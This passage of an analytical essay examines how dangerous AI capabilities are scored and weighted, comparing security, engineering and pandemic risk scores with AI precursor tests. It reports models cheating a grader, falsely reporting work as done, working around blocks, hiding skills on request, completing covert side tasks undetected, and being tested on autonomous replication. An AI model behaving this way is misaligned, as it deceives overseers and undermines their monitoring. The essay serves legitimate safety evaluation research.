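A later trial tested whether such skill helps beginners in a real laboratory. Active Site, a non-profit organisation, gave 153 novices eight weeks to complete three basic tasks involved in reconstructing a virus. All could use the internet, and half could also use AI models from summer 2025. Parry, Williams and colleagues report in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* that 77 people predicted the results before they came in.

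| Share completing all three tasks | Internet only | Internet and AI |
|---|---|---|
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |
| Median superforecaster | 8% | 16% |
| Median of all 77 | 12% | 27% |
| Median virologist | 30% | 40% |

The *superforecasters*, people with a record of accurate predictions, came closest, and the virologists were furthest off. The panels were small, so this order is uncertain, but it is a warning against choosing experts by their credentials alone. It matters for the weights because the groups tend to disagree about the danger. In a 2022 forecasting tournament, superforecasters generally gave lower estimates of catastrophic biological risk than experts did, according to Williams in *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?*

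The trial suggests that the experts in the earlier study gave the troubleshooting test too much weight. They had expected a fivefold increase in risk if a model passed it, but models of about that standard gave novices no detectable help. This evidence is weak, however, because the percentages amount to five successes without AI and four with it, too few to rule out a sizeable benefit. The trial also didn't cover trained biologists or newer models.

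### Errors that everyone shares

A larger panel helps only with errors that differ from one expert to the next. If each expert's error has a standard deviation of σ, and any two experts' errors correlate at ρ, the error of the average of n experts has a standard deviation of

σ × √(ρ + (1 − ρ)/n)

With ρ at 0.5, this is 0.75σ for nine experts and 0.71σ for 272, so the extra 263 people reduce the typical error by only about 5%. Shared errors are a problem in this field. Most of the forecasters overestimated how much AI would help in the laboratory, and most participants in the earlier study expected it to pass the virology test later than it did. Since the first error exaggerated the danger and the second understated it, no simple correction would fix both.

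Defenders of expert judgement can reply that every set of weights involves judgement. A company that lists four dangerous domains, or an evaluator who averages all tests equally, has also made a judgement, usually without publishing a range or a reason. Scoring systems in public health and software security rely on experts too. Although the pilot had only a few participants, it pinpointed a disagreement that researchers can test, about whether success at hacking puzzles carries over to real malware.

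Jackson and colleagues suggest some checks that don't require a catastrophe. Analysts can vary one estimate to see whether the result changes much, or check whether different experts' numbers put the factors in the same order. Agreement on the order may be enough to decide which defence to strengthen or which test to build first, but an overall score also depends on the sizes of the weights. For example, weights of 50, 49 and 1 have the same order as weights of 90, 6 and 4, but can produce a different ranking of two models.

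Near-term questions offer a better check because their answers arrive within months. Parry and colleagues scored the forecasters on 12 questions that the trial had settled, and the 15 most accurate were ten superforecasters and five biosecurity experts. Before the results were known, the median forecast that people would cause a large outbreak in 2028 was 0.18% among these 15 and 0.3% among all 77. Of the 65 who answered again after seeing the results, 26 lowered their forecast, 30 kept it and nine raised it, and the median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. They said they would roughly double their estimate of the risk if a future trial found a fivefold benefit from AI. Further trials could therefore change the weight of laboratory skill by amounts the forecasters had committed to in advance.

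But such trials can't test the last step, from novices' success in a laboratory to an epidemic. The chance of ten years without an outbreak would be 97% if the true risk were 0.3% a year, and 99% if it were 0.1%. Even a decade of experience would therefore hardly show which forecast was right, although the higher one implies three times as much expected harm.

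## Severity scores in other fields

Computer security teams, factory engineers and public health agencies have used expert judgement to score dangers for decades. Researchers have compared some of these scores with real outcomes, which nobody can yet do for forecasts of AI catastrophe.

### Scoring software flaws

The Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) rates the severity of a software flaw from 0 to 10. An analyst records several facts about the flaw, such as whether an attacker can reach it over a network and whether it exposes confidential data, and the combination determines the score. Version 4.0 allows about 15 million combinations but only 101 scores. FIRST's *Common Vulnerability Scoring System version 4.0 User Guide* (2023), from the non-profit association that owns the system, describes how its working group got from one to the other:

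1. They sorted the combinations into 270 sets and treated the members of a set as roughly equal.
2. Experts compared the sets and judged which were more severe.
3. The Elo algorithm, which ranks chess players by their results, turned these comparisons into a single order.
4. Five of the group's 30 or more members marked where "medium", "high" and "critical" should begin, and the group averaged their answers.
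5. A clustering method assigned the sets in each band to the available scores, such as 9.0 to 10.0 for critical flaws. Small adjustments then made sure that any change in the facts changes the score.

Judging which of two flaws is worse is easier than putting a number on either. But the Elo points measure how reliably experts judge one flaw worse than another, not how much worse it is. If all the experts thought flaw A slightly worse than flaw B, the method would place the two flaws far apart. A score of 8 therefore doesn't mean twice the damage of a 4. CERT/CC, a security centre at Carnegie Mellon University, leaves the numbers out of its own implementation and gives only the severity bands.

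Version 3 used an equation that drew heavy criticism. It assigned numbers to ordered categories without justifying them (0.62 for an attacker on an adjacent network, for example) and raised one of its terms to the 15th power. In *Measuring the Common Vulnerability Scoring System Base Score Equation*, Mell, Spring and colleagues (2022) agree that such arithmetic is mostly invalid, but argue that it does no harm if people use the scores only to rank flaws and the ranking matches expert opinion. To test whether it does, they had 12 experts compare the 66 most common types of flaw. The equation's scores differed from the nearest scores that fully agreed with the experts' combined view by 0.13 points on average, and never by more than 0.40.

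This is good evidence that the equation summarises the experts' opinions. But the 12 experts belonged to the group that maintains CVSS, so the study could not show whether the flaws they considered worst do the most damage. Users also apply the criteria inconsistently. When 59 users rated the same flaws a second time, 68% gave different severity ratings.

### Why security teams added a probability

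FIRST warns that the CVSS base score measures severity and shouldn't be used alone to assess risk. According to TechTarget's *CERT/CC's Art Manion says CVSS scoring needs to be replaced*, researchers at Carnegie Mellon complain that too many organisations do that. The difference matters because attackers ignore most flaws. Jacobs, Romanosky and colleagues (2023), in *Enhancing Vulnerability Prioritization*, found evidence of attacks on only 6.4% of 192,035 published flaws. *When Cyber Scoring Systems Diverge* (2026) describes an analysis of about 132,000 flaws that found no clear correlation between a flaw's severity and how likely attackers are to use it.

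Jacobs and others therefore built the Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS), which estimates the probability that attackers will exploit a flaw in the next 30 days. Its weights come from data. The third version was trained on 6.4 million records of attacks to identify which of 1,477 facts about a flaw, such as whether working attack code is public, are associated with exploitation. *Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS)* (2019) describes a sample in which a company that repaired every flaw with a CVSS score of 9 or more would have repaired 813 flaws, including 25% of those that attackers exploited. With the first version of EPSS, it could have covered the same share by repairing 181.

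In a newer test, *Ties at the Top* (Martinuz and Ceravolo, 2026) considers a team that can examine only 5% of new flaws and chooses them 30 days after publication. It then checks which flaws a US government agency added to its list of exploited flaws over the following 180 days.

| Flaws published | Later listed as exploited | Caught with CVSS | Caught with EPSS |
|---|---|---|---|
| March to December 2025 | 40 | 5 | 16 |
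| January to March 2026 | 11 | 4 | 3 |

The 2026 numbers are too small to show which system is better, and a different way of breaking ties could reverse their order. Ties are a serious problem for CVSS: in the 2025 group, 1,678 of the 1,919 flaws on its list scored 9.8, as did others left off the list, so the team would have been choosing among them by publication date. The best possible tie-breaking would have raised the CVSS catch from 5 to 9, still well below 16. AI evaluators have the same difficulty when several models get nearly full marks on a hacking test.

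EPSS also fails to flag many exploited flaws in advance. *Conflicting Scores, Confusing Signals* (2025) examined 1,226 exploited flaws and found that EPSS had given fewer than 20% of them a probability above 50% before the agency listed them. About 22% had no prediction by then. The missing predictions are a gap, but the low ones aren't necessarily wrong. If EPSS gives a hundred flaws a 10% chance each and attackers exploit ten of them, the predictions were accurate, even though none was above 50%.

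Multiplying a vulnerability's EPSS probability by its CVSS score doesn't give expected harm, because CVSS scores only rank vulnerabilities by severity and don't measure the amount of harm.

### Multiplying ranks

This mistake is routine in failure mode and effects analysis, which grew out of a US military procedure of the 1940s. A team of engineers lists the ways a product could fail and rates each from 1 to 10 for severity, occurrence and detection, where a high detection rating means the failure is hard to catch in time. In the traditional version, the team multiplies the three ratings and deals with the highest-scoring failures first.

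| Failure | Severity | Occurrence | Detection | Product | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brakes fail | 10 | 2 | 2 | 40 | 14 |
| Radio cuts out | 4 | 5 | 3 | 60 | 12 |

The radio has a higher product than the brakes. Multiplying the ratings treats a severity of 10 as two and a half times as bad as a 4, but the ratings show only which failure is worse, not by how much. Suppose a brake failure costs $10 million, happens in one car in 100,000, and gets past inspectors 10% of the time. The expected loss is $10 per car. If a radio failure costs $1,000, happens in one car in 1,000, and gets past inspectors 20% of the time, the expected loss is 20 cents per car. The expected loss from brake failures is then 50 times as large, despite their lower product.

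On many rating scales, each extra point stands for a multiple, such as ten times the damage or ten times the frequency. The ratings then behave like logarithms, so the team should add them. If every point on all three scales meant a factor of ten, the brakes, with a sum of 14, would be a hundred times as important as the radio, with a sum of 12. Adding is right only if the scales work this way, which teams seldom check.

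The formula gives the three ratings equal influence by convention. A manufacturer can compare its occurrence ratings with warranty claims, but this doesn't test the formula. In 2019, a joint handbook from the American and German car industries replaced the product of the ratings with a table that assigns a priority to each combination of ratings and puts the most emphasis on severity.

A *risk matrix* is a simpler, related method that sorts hazards into a grid by likelihood and severity and gives each cell a rating such as "low" or "high". In *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (2008), the risk analyst Louis Anthony Cox showed that typical matrices can reliably compare only a small share of pairs of hazards and can rate a smaller risk above a larger one. When more severe hazards tend to be less frequent, a matrix can do worse than chance.

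Suppose likelihood and severity both run from 0 to 1, and each scale is split at 0.5. A hazard is "low" if it falls in the lower half of both scales and "medium" if it falls in the upper half of one. A hazard at 0.375 on both scales has an expected harm of 0.14 and is "low". Another with a likelihood of 0.05 and a severity of 0.70 has an expected harm of 0.035 but is "medium". If likelihood and severity always add up to 0.75, as they do here, every "low" hazard has a higher expected harm than every "medium" one, so the labels rank hazards less accurately than a coin toss would. This pattern is especially concerning for catastrophes, since the most severe events are usually the rarest.

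### Scoring flu viruses before a pandemic

The closest precedent for weighting AI capabilities is the *Influenza Risk Assessment Tool* of the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC). It scores flu viruses that circulate in animals before they cause a pandemic. Experts rate a virus from 1 to 10 on ten criteria, including how well it spreads between laboratory animals and how ill it makes people. These ratings produce two scores. The emergence score estimates the risk that the virus will start to spread easily among people, and the impact score estimates how much harm it would do if that happened.

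Trock, Burke and Cox (2015), in *Development of Framework for Assessing Influenza Virus Pandemic Risk* (a different Cox), explain the weights. A panel of experts ranked the ten criteria once for each score. A formula then turned each rank into a weight:

Wₖ = (1/k + 1/(k + 1) + … + 1/K) / K

K is the number of criteria and k is the rank. With two criteria the weights are 0.75 and 0.25. The ranking implies only that the first weight is between 0.5 and 1, and the formula takes the midpoint. With ten criteria, the weights start at 0.2929, 0.1929 and 0.1429 and end at 0.01. (Trock and her co-authors print the last one as 0.001, but the weights add up to 1 only if it is 0.01. Readers can catch such slips because CDC published the weights.)

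This determines how far apart the weights should be, which expert rankings usually leave open. It is reasonable when only the order is known, but it ignores how strongly the experts favor a criterion. For emergence, 27 of 29 experts called human infections the "most important" criterion, but it would have had the same weight if it had come first by a single vote.

| Virus | Emergence | Impact |
|---|---|---|
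| H5N1 bird flu, Vietnam, 2004 | 5.18 | 6.60 |
| H3N2 variant, Indiana, 2011 | 6.55 | 5.42 |
| H1N1 from North American ducks | 2.28 | 2.38 |

Each virus has the same ten ratings in both columns, but the top two viruses change places. Averaging the two scores would give 5.9 for H5N1 and 6.0 for the H3N2 variant, hiding that they are dangerous for different reasons. Trock and colleagues suggest testing the weights by swapping the ranks of two criteria. If the top two criteria for emergence are swapped, the H3N2 variant rises to 7.02 and H5N1 falls to 4.91, so the order of the two viruses for emergence stays the same.

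Missing data caused more trouble in April 2013, when experts scored H7N9, a virus that had just infected people in China. They did not yet have results on how it spread between laboratory animals and gave that criterion the minimum rating of 1, and the emergence score came to 5.2. A month later, early results raised the rating to 7 and the score to 6.2. The impact score barely moved, because the criterion has little weight in it. The maximum rating of 10 would have made the April emergence score about 7.0, so the evidence at the time supported only a range from 5.2 to 7.0. An AI developer that has not finished a biology test should likewise publish a range instead of leaving the test out.

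A weighted sum also lets high ratings make up for a low rating on an essential trait. A virus rated 1 for transmission between animals and 10 for everything else would have an emergence score of 8.3, which CDC counts as high risk, although a virus that cannot spread is unlikely to cause a pandemic. Few real viruses would have such uneven ratings, because the traits tend to go together. AI models may have abilities this uneven, especially if their developers train them for a particular field or remove dangerous material from their training data.

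Nobody has been able to test the scores against pandemics, because the flu pandemics of the past century or so began in 1918, 1957, 1968 and 2009, all before the tool existed. CDC states that the tool cannot predict the next pandemic, but uses the scores to decide which viruses to study and which vaccines to develop. A rough ranking is often enough for those decisions. The official labels are less useful, since any score from 4.0 to 7.9 is "moderate". That range includes both H5N1 and the H3N2 variant in the table, as well as the strain from Texas that experts assessed in CDC's *Influenza Risk Assessment Tool (IRAT)* (2024), when H5N1 was spreading among American cows.

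### Attackers who choose

A terrorist, unlike a flu virus, may look for the weakest defence. The US Department of Homeland Security completed its first large assessment of bioterrorism in 2006, covering 28 disease agents and toxins. It used a probabilistic model of the kind described earlier, and experts supplied many of the numbers. A National Research Council committee reviewed the assessment in *Department of Homeland Security Bioterrorism Risk Assessment: A Call for Change* (2008). The committee found errors in the mathematics and modelling, considered the method needlessly complicated, and recommended against using it.

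One main objection was that the assessment treated terrorists' decisions as chance events with fixed probabilities. Suppose attackers choose agent X 80% of the time and agent Y 20% of the time, and that an attack kills 1,000 people with X or 900 with Y. The expected toll is 980. A vaccine then reduces deaths from X to 100. With fixed probabilities, the expected toll falls to 260, and the vaccine seems to save 720 lives per attack. But if attackers hear about the vaccine and switch to Y, they kill 900 people, and the vaccine saves only 80. Risk weights for AI have the same weakness. If a developer removes a model's knowledge of one kind of attack, the skills needed for the attacker's next best option become more important.

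The committee also objected that the department had normalised its results, reporting each agent's risk only relative to the others. Relative figures stay the same if every risk doubles. An evaluator who divides risk weights by their total to get an ordinary average loses the same information. The evaluator should also publish the total, in deaths or dollars per year, so readers can tell whether the total risk has grown.

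Real attacks were too rare to test the assessment as a whole. The committee could still find faults in the assessment by checking its structure and arithmetic, and AI developers could let outsiders do the same with their risk estimates.

### AI scores of this kind

A risk score for AI should separate severity from likelihood, avoid multiplying ranks, use public weights, and be testable against outcomes. Existing schemes meet some of these conditions.

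*Risk Management for Mitigating Benchmark Failure Modes* (McGregor, Lu et al., 2025) adapts failure analysis to AI benchmarks. It lists 57 ways in which a benchmark can mislead the people who rely on it. Each has a severity from 0 to 1 and a likelihood that starts at 1, and a benchmark earns points for precautions that lower either. For example, if developers can run a test as often as they like, they can more easily tune a model to it. This problem has a severity of 0.8, and restricting access cuts its likelihood by 70%, which earns the benchmark 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.56 points.

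McGregor and colleagues keep severity and likelihood apart and publish the complete list with its scores. But the severities are expert ratings with labels such as "critical" and "degraded", so multiplying and adding them is as doubtful as it is for brakes and radios. Eliminating five minor problems with a severity of 0.2 counts as much as eliminating one that would make the benchmark useless. When five reviewers scored the same benchmark separately, they all agreed on 117 of 196 precautions. Their agreement was 0.53 on a scale where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect. A test against outcomes would have to show that people who rely on high-scoring benchmarks make better decisions.

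The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a non-profit group, has extended CVSS to AI agents. Its AI Vulnerability Scoring System, in a 2025 draft, averages a flaw's CVSS score with a second score for ten traits of the agent, such as its autonomy and its access to tools. Each trait counts equally and gets 0, 0.5 or 1. The weights are public, but the average combines two scales with no common unit. Equal weights also imply that opaque reasoning is as dangerous as the freedom to act without approval.

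Saeri and colleagues asked experts for probabilities, which avoids arithmetic on ranks. Analysts can use these probabilities to calculate expected harm once someone assigns a value to each level of harm. By the early 2030s, researchers will also be able to check some of the forecasts. But the experts rated broad risks, not tasks.

### Where the comparison breaks down

AI models have far more relevant traits than viruses or software flaws. Experts can rank ten criteria in an afternoon, but comparing every pair among 100 tasks takes 4,950 judgements. The importance of one task may also depend on how well the model does others. CVSS's designers kept the work manageable by grouping combinations of traits first. AI evaluators could group tasks by the step of an attack they help with, then ask experts to compare the groups.

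The weights would also need revising much more often. CDC still lists its flu criteria in the order that Trock and her co-authors published in 2015. It can do this because the basic biology of influenza changes slowly. AI agents, by contrast, removed an important obstacle for novice hackers within months of RAND's first trial.

The lack of outcome data is harder to fix. EPSS could learn its weights because attackers had exploited 12,243 different flaws in six and a half years. No AI catastrophe has happened, so an evaluator would have to learn from smaller harms, such as fraud and ordinary break-ins. This would usefully test whether a hacking score predicts any real damage. But criminals who want money choose different targets from people who want to cause a disaster, so weights that predict theft well may be wrong for attacks on power grids.

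Unlike viruses, AI developers can respond to being scored. If the weight given to each test is public, a company that wants a low danger score knows which results to lower. It might remove the skill, which would be welcome, or merely train the model to fail the test. Evaluators can make the second option harder by keeping the test questions secret while publishing the weights.

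## Simpler skills as early warnings

An evaluator may want to count a task because success at it would add to harm, as with exploit development, or because success is an early sign of a dangerous ability. The risk weight covers only the added harm, so a skill that merely tends to appear before a dangerous one has a risk weight of zero. Testing for that skill can still be worthwhile, because a warning gives people time to prepare.

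Warning tests don't belong in the same average as tests of dangerous abilities. Suppose a danger score gives equal weight to ten tests, six of which are easy warning tests. A model that passes those six and fails the other four gets 60%, though it may be unable to hurt anyone. However well a warning test predicts, it is useful only if the developer would respond to the result by running harder tests or adding safeguards.

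### Necessary, component or correlated

A *precursor skill* is a simpler ability that normally appears before a dangerous one and can serve as a warning of it. One such dangerous ability is autonomous replication, in which a model copies itself onto computers its developer doesn't control and keeps the copies running. How much a precursor skill reveals about the dangerous ability depends on how the two are related.

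- A *necessary* skill is one that the dangerous ability can't do without. A model that can't run commands on a remote machine can't install itself there.
- A *component* is one of the steps that make up the ability. Renting a server is a component, but not a necessary one, because the model could break into a server instead.
- A *correlated* skill improves at about the same time, usually because both depend on general ability. A model that can replicate will probably be good at competition mathematics, but it has no use for it.

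A necessary skill can also be a component. Components have their own risk weights, so a test of one can count towards a danger score as well as give a warning.

### Ruling danger out

Failing a test of a necessary skill is strong evidence that a model lacks the dangerous ability, but passing is much weaker evidence that the model has it, since the model may lack something else it needs. Karnofsky (2024), in *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI*, bases a testing strategy on this. He starts from a "limit eval", the hardest test of the dangerous ability that anyone could run in practice. For example, the model might have to guide an amateur through a safe task as difficult as making a chemical or biological weapon. Such tests are slow and costly, so he suggests designing cheaper ones that a model would have to pass to do well on the limit eval. Testers can then skip the limit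 eval for any model that fails a cheaper test.

Suppose there is a 10% chance that a new model has some dangerous ability, and a tester runs one of four precursor tests.

| Test | Pass rate with the ability | Pass rate without it | Chance of the ability after a fail | Chance after a pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Necessary skill | 98% | 40% | 0.4% | 21% |
| Correlated skill | 80% | 40% | 3.6% | 18% |
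| Necessary skill, carelessly tested | 78% | 32% | 3.4% | 21% |
| Necessary skill that nearly all models have | 98% | 95% | 4.3% | 10% |

In the top row, 100 of 1,000 such models have the dangerous ability, and 2 of those fail the test through bad luck. Of the 900 without it, 540 fail. So 2 of the 542 models that fail have the ability, or 0.4%, compared with 98 of the 458 that pass, or 21%. If the skill is only correlated with the dangerous ability, a model that fails is about ten times as likely to have that ability.

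Careless testing does nearly as much damage. The third row assumes the tester fails to bring out the skill in one case in five. A model might also hide a skill on purpose. According to AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, models can do this when told to, but an automated search of more than 2,700 test transcripts found no model planning it unprompted.

In the last row, a pass leaves the estimate unchanged at 10%. Karnofsky foresaw this problem. In 2024, developers could use easy tests, such as questions about weapons, because models failed them. He warned that once models passed, these tests would neither reassure developers nor clearly indicate danger.

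### How much warning

A warning also has to come early enough. If the length of task that models can complete doubles every d months, the time between mastering the precursor and reaching the dangerous ability is

lead time = d × log₂(T / t)

where t is the time an expert needs for the precursor task and T is the time an expert needs for the dangerous one. If the precursor takes an hour and the attack takes 32 hours, the gap is five doublings. AISI's report, which covers models up to October 2025, put the doubling time for cyber tasks at roughly eight months at most, which would give up to 40 months of warning. At the 4.7 months that AISI estimated in February 2026, the warning shrinks to less than 24 months. AISI has since observed that recent models exceeded its earlier trends, so even this may be too long. Infrequent testing uses up more of it, because a developer that tests every four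 months may notice the precursor four months late.

An easier precursor gives more warning time. Choosing a 15-minute task instead of an hour-long one adds two doublings of task length, or about nine months at the faster pace, but more harmless models will pass it. A harder precursor gives fewer false alarms but may leave no time to act on a real one. Evaluators therefore need a series of tests of increasing difficulty.

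Researchers have rarely tested how well precursors forecast later skills. Howe (2026), in *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, did so with small language models learning *induction*, the ability to continue a sequence that appeared earlier in the text. Induction depends on a part of the network that keeps track of the previous word or word fragment, and this part forms first. In 30 training runs that differed only in their random seed, it appeared a median of 975 training steps before induction, or about 15% of the run. Runs in which it formed earlier also learned induction earlier, with a rank correlation of 0.977. A rule based on the model's overall prediction error ranked the runs equally well but gave only 50 steps of warning.

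Howe then designed an artificial language in which tracking the previous word was useful for its own sake, and trained ten models that had no way to learn induction. The precursor formed in all ten, so an alarm based on it alone would have been false every time. The false alarms disappeared when the alarm also required early signs of copying behaviour. Across 80 runs, the alarm typically came about 84% of the way to the emergence of induction, so the warning was shorter when models learned faster. These models were tiny, and Howe knew which part of the network to watch. For most dangerous abilities, researchers don't know of such a part and have to test behaviour.

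### Replication, stealth and situational awareness

RepliBench, AISI's benchmark for autonomous replication, has 20 tests of component skills, such as passing the identity checks that financial services require and buying computing power from a cloud provider. AISI reports results for 11 tests, which cover four stages: obtaining the model's weights, obtaining computing power, copying the model onto it, and keeping the copy there. The best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time, and by summer 2025 two models succeeded more than 60% of the time.

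Newer public scores are hard to find. In April 2026 TakeoverBench, a website that tracks tests of dangerous capabilities, listed Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 68% as the best score and showed no result for this test from the previous 13 months. This figure may cover a different set of tasks from AISI's. The published scores are a poor guide to how close today's models are to replicating, because these models are far more capable than those tested.

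The average also hides which stages models fail at. In AISI's tests, models did best at getting money and computing power, and struggled to copy themselves onto new machines and stay there. Replication requires every stage, so the stages where models are weakest have the largest risk weights, as in the four-step attack discussed earlier. The early stages are more useful as warnings because models learn to do them sooner. AISI cautions that all the tasks are simplified and that a model in the real world would also have to avoid detection.

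Google DeepMind tests two skills that a model would need to work against its developer in secret. *Stealth* is the ability to get around monitoring unnoticed. *Situational awareness* is a model's knowledge of itself and its surroundings, including whether it is being tested. A developer would probably catch a model that tried this without either skill.

*Gemini* (2023), Google's report on its first Gemini models, calls its tests of dangerous capabilities an "early warning system". One tested whether the models could reason about and modify the computer systems around them when they had an incentive to. *Gemini 2.5* (2025) uses such results as evidence that the risk of severe harm is low, because they showed that the models had limited situational awareness.

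This argument is harder to make for newer models. TakeoverBench lists a score of 85% for Claude Opus 4.5 on another test, the Situational Awareness Dataset. In June 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos 5 remarked more often than earlier models that it was being tested, although it did worse than Mythos Preview on two tests of evading safeguards. By September, Anthropic counted Mythos 5.1 among the most capable models it had tested at completing covert side tasks without detection. The company takes this as weak evidence that the model may be harder to monitor, which is fair because passing a precursor test can't support a much stronger conclusion.

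### Anthropic's research tasks

For a long time, Anthropic used a set of automated research tasks to show that its models were well short of its threshold for automated AI research. It compared the models' results with what a human expert could achieve in a given number of hours.

| Task | Human threshold | Opus 4.6 | Mythos Preview | Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speeding up a low-level program | 300× (40 hours) | 190× | 399× | 431× |
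| Forecasting a time series (lower error is better) | 5.3 (40 hours) | 5.8 | 4.55 | 4.51 |
| Speeding up the training of a small language model | 4× (4 to 8 hours) | 31× | 61× | 70× |
| Training a four-legged robot | 12 (4 hours) | 21.0 | 30.9 | 29.5 |
| Writing a compiler (complex tests passed) | 90% (40 hours) | 65.8% | 77.2% | 85.3% |

Anthropic wrote in the Mythos Preview system card that the model exceeded the top human thresholds on all the tasks, so the tasks no longer provided evidence that its capabilities were below the dangerous level. The card's table shows one exception, the compiler task, and the June card for Mythos 5 accordingly says "all but one".

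Anthropic rightly doesn't argue that this one failure rules out the danger. It would if AI research required writing such a compiler, no matter how many other tasks the model passed, but a model could plausibly speed up AI research without that skill. The company had only called the skills behind its tasks "likely prerequisite". The compiler score also rose by 8 points between April and June, and another gain of that size would take it past the threshold.

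Some failures on these tasks were misleading too. Opus 4.6 missed the 40-hour threshold on the low-level program with Anthropic's standard tools, but reached 427× with experimental ones. Opus 4.8 sped up language model training by only 33×, compared with 51× for its predecessor, Opus 4.7. It usually stopped after one further round of improvements, but its best attempts came close to Opus 4.7's. Passes can also mislead. Mythos Preview cheated in some runs, for example by training a forecasting model on the data the grader would use to test it. Anthropic excluded those runs from the scores.

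### From test scores to daily use

Mythos Preview could beat these thresholds without being able to do a researcher's job, because the tasks had clear goals and results a computer could check. In an outside test, it rediscovered four of the five main insights from an unpublished machine learning project, compared with two for Opus 4.6. But it judged its own ideas poorly, tested them too little, and drew overconfident conclusions.

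Anthropic therefore based its decision mainly on daily use of the model. Its Responsible Scaling Officer, who oversees the safety policy, talked with employees and watched their work, and concluded that the model was not close to replacing researchers and engineers, especially senior ones. The company conceded that it was hard to show outsiders the basis for this judgement, but it did publish some examples of failures. In one, the model made a program faster and then ran about 160 more experiments, mostly rerunning the same code to get a lucky measurement.

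Anthropic surveyed 18 staff for supporting evidence. One thought the model could already replace an entry-level researcher or engineer, and four gave it a 50% chance of doing so after three months of work on its tools. Anthropic suspected that talking to the respondents would lower these numbers, as it had for the previous model, but did not talk to them this time. The company considered the results consistent with its conclusion, but they support it only weakly, since more than a quarter of the respondents apparently put the chance at 50% or higher.

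The February risk report on Opus 4.6 had used a similar survey of 16 staff as its main evidence. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) found several faults in the survey. The lowest answer to the most important question was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)", so someone who put the chance at 1% had to choose the same answer as someone who put it at 45%. The survey included a statement that Anthropic would use it to rule a danger level in or out, and the heading above the key question referred to capabilities "we don't expect to see". METR also doubted that people can judge how much AI affects their own work, because it had found such judgements unreliable in earlier research.

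Anthropic followed up only with the five respondents whose first answers implied more risk. Four then chose the lowest answer. The fifth never answered the question directly, but METR (2026) found that Anthropic had counted the missing answer as a no.

METR's most important objection is that AI could speed up research progress enormously even if no model could replace an entry-level researcher. AI might do all the engineering, experiments and analysis while people chose the direction of the research. The absence of the skill in the survey therefore can't rule out the danger.

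METR nevertheless agreed that the risk of a catastrophe from Opus 4.6 automating research was very low. It relied on its own tests and on months of public use without credible reports that the model had automated a dangerous field of research. It would probably have disagreed if it had seen only Anthropic's report. For future surveys, it recommended more respondents, neutral wording, and an answer option such as "<1% chance".

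By June, Anthropic was using a larger sample of real work. It had Claude search 886 everyday uses of Mythos 5 for clear problems, including mistakes a competent employee wouldn't make. In 41 cases the model had stated a guess as fact without checking it, in 16 it had reported work as done or verified when it wasn't, and in 9 it had worked around a block instead of stopping. Counting errors in real work is better than asking 18 people for their impressions, but Anthropic gives no comparable count for its human staff. An assistant that needs correcting in one job out of ten might still greatly speed up a research team.

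The June card also draws on Anthropic's general index, on mostly unpublished internal measures of research speed, and on outside tests. METR gave Mythos 5 38 of its hardest software tasks and could not find an upper limit to the model's abilities, though it thought the model probably couldn't automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks. In July, Anthropic again cited the gap between its model, Opus 5, and its research staff. The September card keeps these kinds of evidence and adds a test called CoBench.

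This evidence is closer to the real danger than the old tasks were, but it comes later. By the time a staff member notices that a model can do a colleague's job, the warning is no longer early. Anthropic has described trends in capability as "highly noisy and backward-looking".

### When the order breaks down

Precursor tests rely on AI acquiring skills in a predictable order, usually the order in which people learn them. This has roughly held for cyber tasks. According to AISI, models completed apprentice-level tasks in 2023 and their first expert-level tasks in 2025, so the easier tasks gave about two years' warning.

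The order has been less regular in biology. AISI found that models outperformed people with PhDs on difficult open-ended questions and were up to 90% better than experts at troubleshooting experiments. Yet they still struggled to design a plasmid (a ring of DNA used in genetic engineering) from start to finish, making errors such as joining the pieces in the wrong order. A biologist with that much knowledge would normally manage it. When models gain the simpler skills without the harder one, the early warning is a false alarm, which is inconvenient but safe.

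It is more dangerous if a model can do without a skill that people need. Before AI agents could carry out attacks themselves, a model had to explain hacking well to help a novice. A tester who treated clear explanation as necessary might have wrongly cleared an agent that explained hacking poorly but could carry out the whole attack. Testers therefore need to recheck which skills are necessary whenever people start to use AI in a new way.

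Anthropic also treats AI research as an early proxy for automated research in other fields, such as weapons and energy. METR thinks this is probably right, but wants an explicit argument, ideally with evidence on how early AI takes over work in each field. AI may well automate its own field first, because that field has good tests and fast feedback. But if it automated part of weapons research before that, the proxy would give no warning.

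A sudden jump in capability can leave little time to prepare, even when the simpler skill appears first. Opus 4.6 found security flaws in the Firefox browser but turned them into working exploits only twice in several hundred attempts. In a later version of this test, Mythos Preview produced exploits reliably. The test left out some of the browser's protections, and nearly all the successes used the same two flaws, but Mythos Preview stayed ahead when Anthropic removed those flaws. Finding flaws had come before exploiting them, as expected. But Opus 4.6 came out in February, and Anthropic's staff were using an early version of Mythos Preview by the 24th of that month. A developer that waited for Opus 4.6's results before preparing would have had less than four weeks.

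## Average performance and rare successes

Opus 4.6 produced two working Firefox exploits in several hundred attempts, a success rate below 1%. A test that averaged these results would have scored the model close to zero, even though an attacker who ran it several hundred times would have had two exploits. Averages can also hide one dangerous skill among many failed tasks, or a tiny chance of an enormous loss among many harmless outcomes. Repeated attempts, best results and extreme losses each need a different measure.

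### One try or many

Many benchmarks report *pass@1*, the share of tasks a model solves on a single try. *Pass@k*, or best-of-k scoring, counts a task as solved if at least one of k tries succeeds. If each try succeeds with probability p, independently of the others,

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

A model with a 3% chance per try has a 95% chance of succeeding at least once in 100 tries.

Benchmarks use different values of k. Most of the tests in Epoch AI's Cyber index use pass@1, but the smart contract test uses pass@8, OpenAI's hacking puzzles use pass@12, and its simulated networks use pass@16. A model with a 20% chance per try on every task would score 20% at pass@1, 83% at pass@8, 93% at pass@12 and 97% at pass@16. The index can allow for this because a higher k just makes a benchmark look easier, but the raw percentages can't be compared directly.

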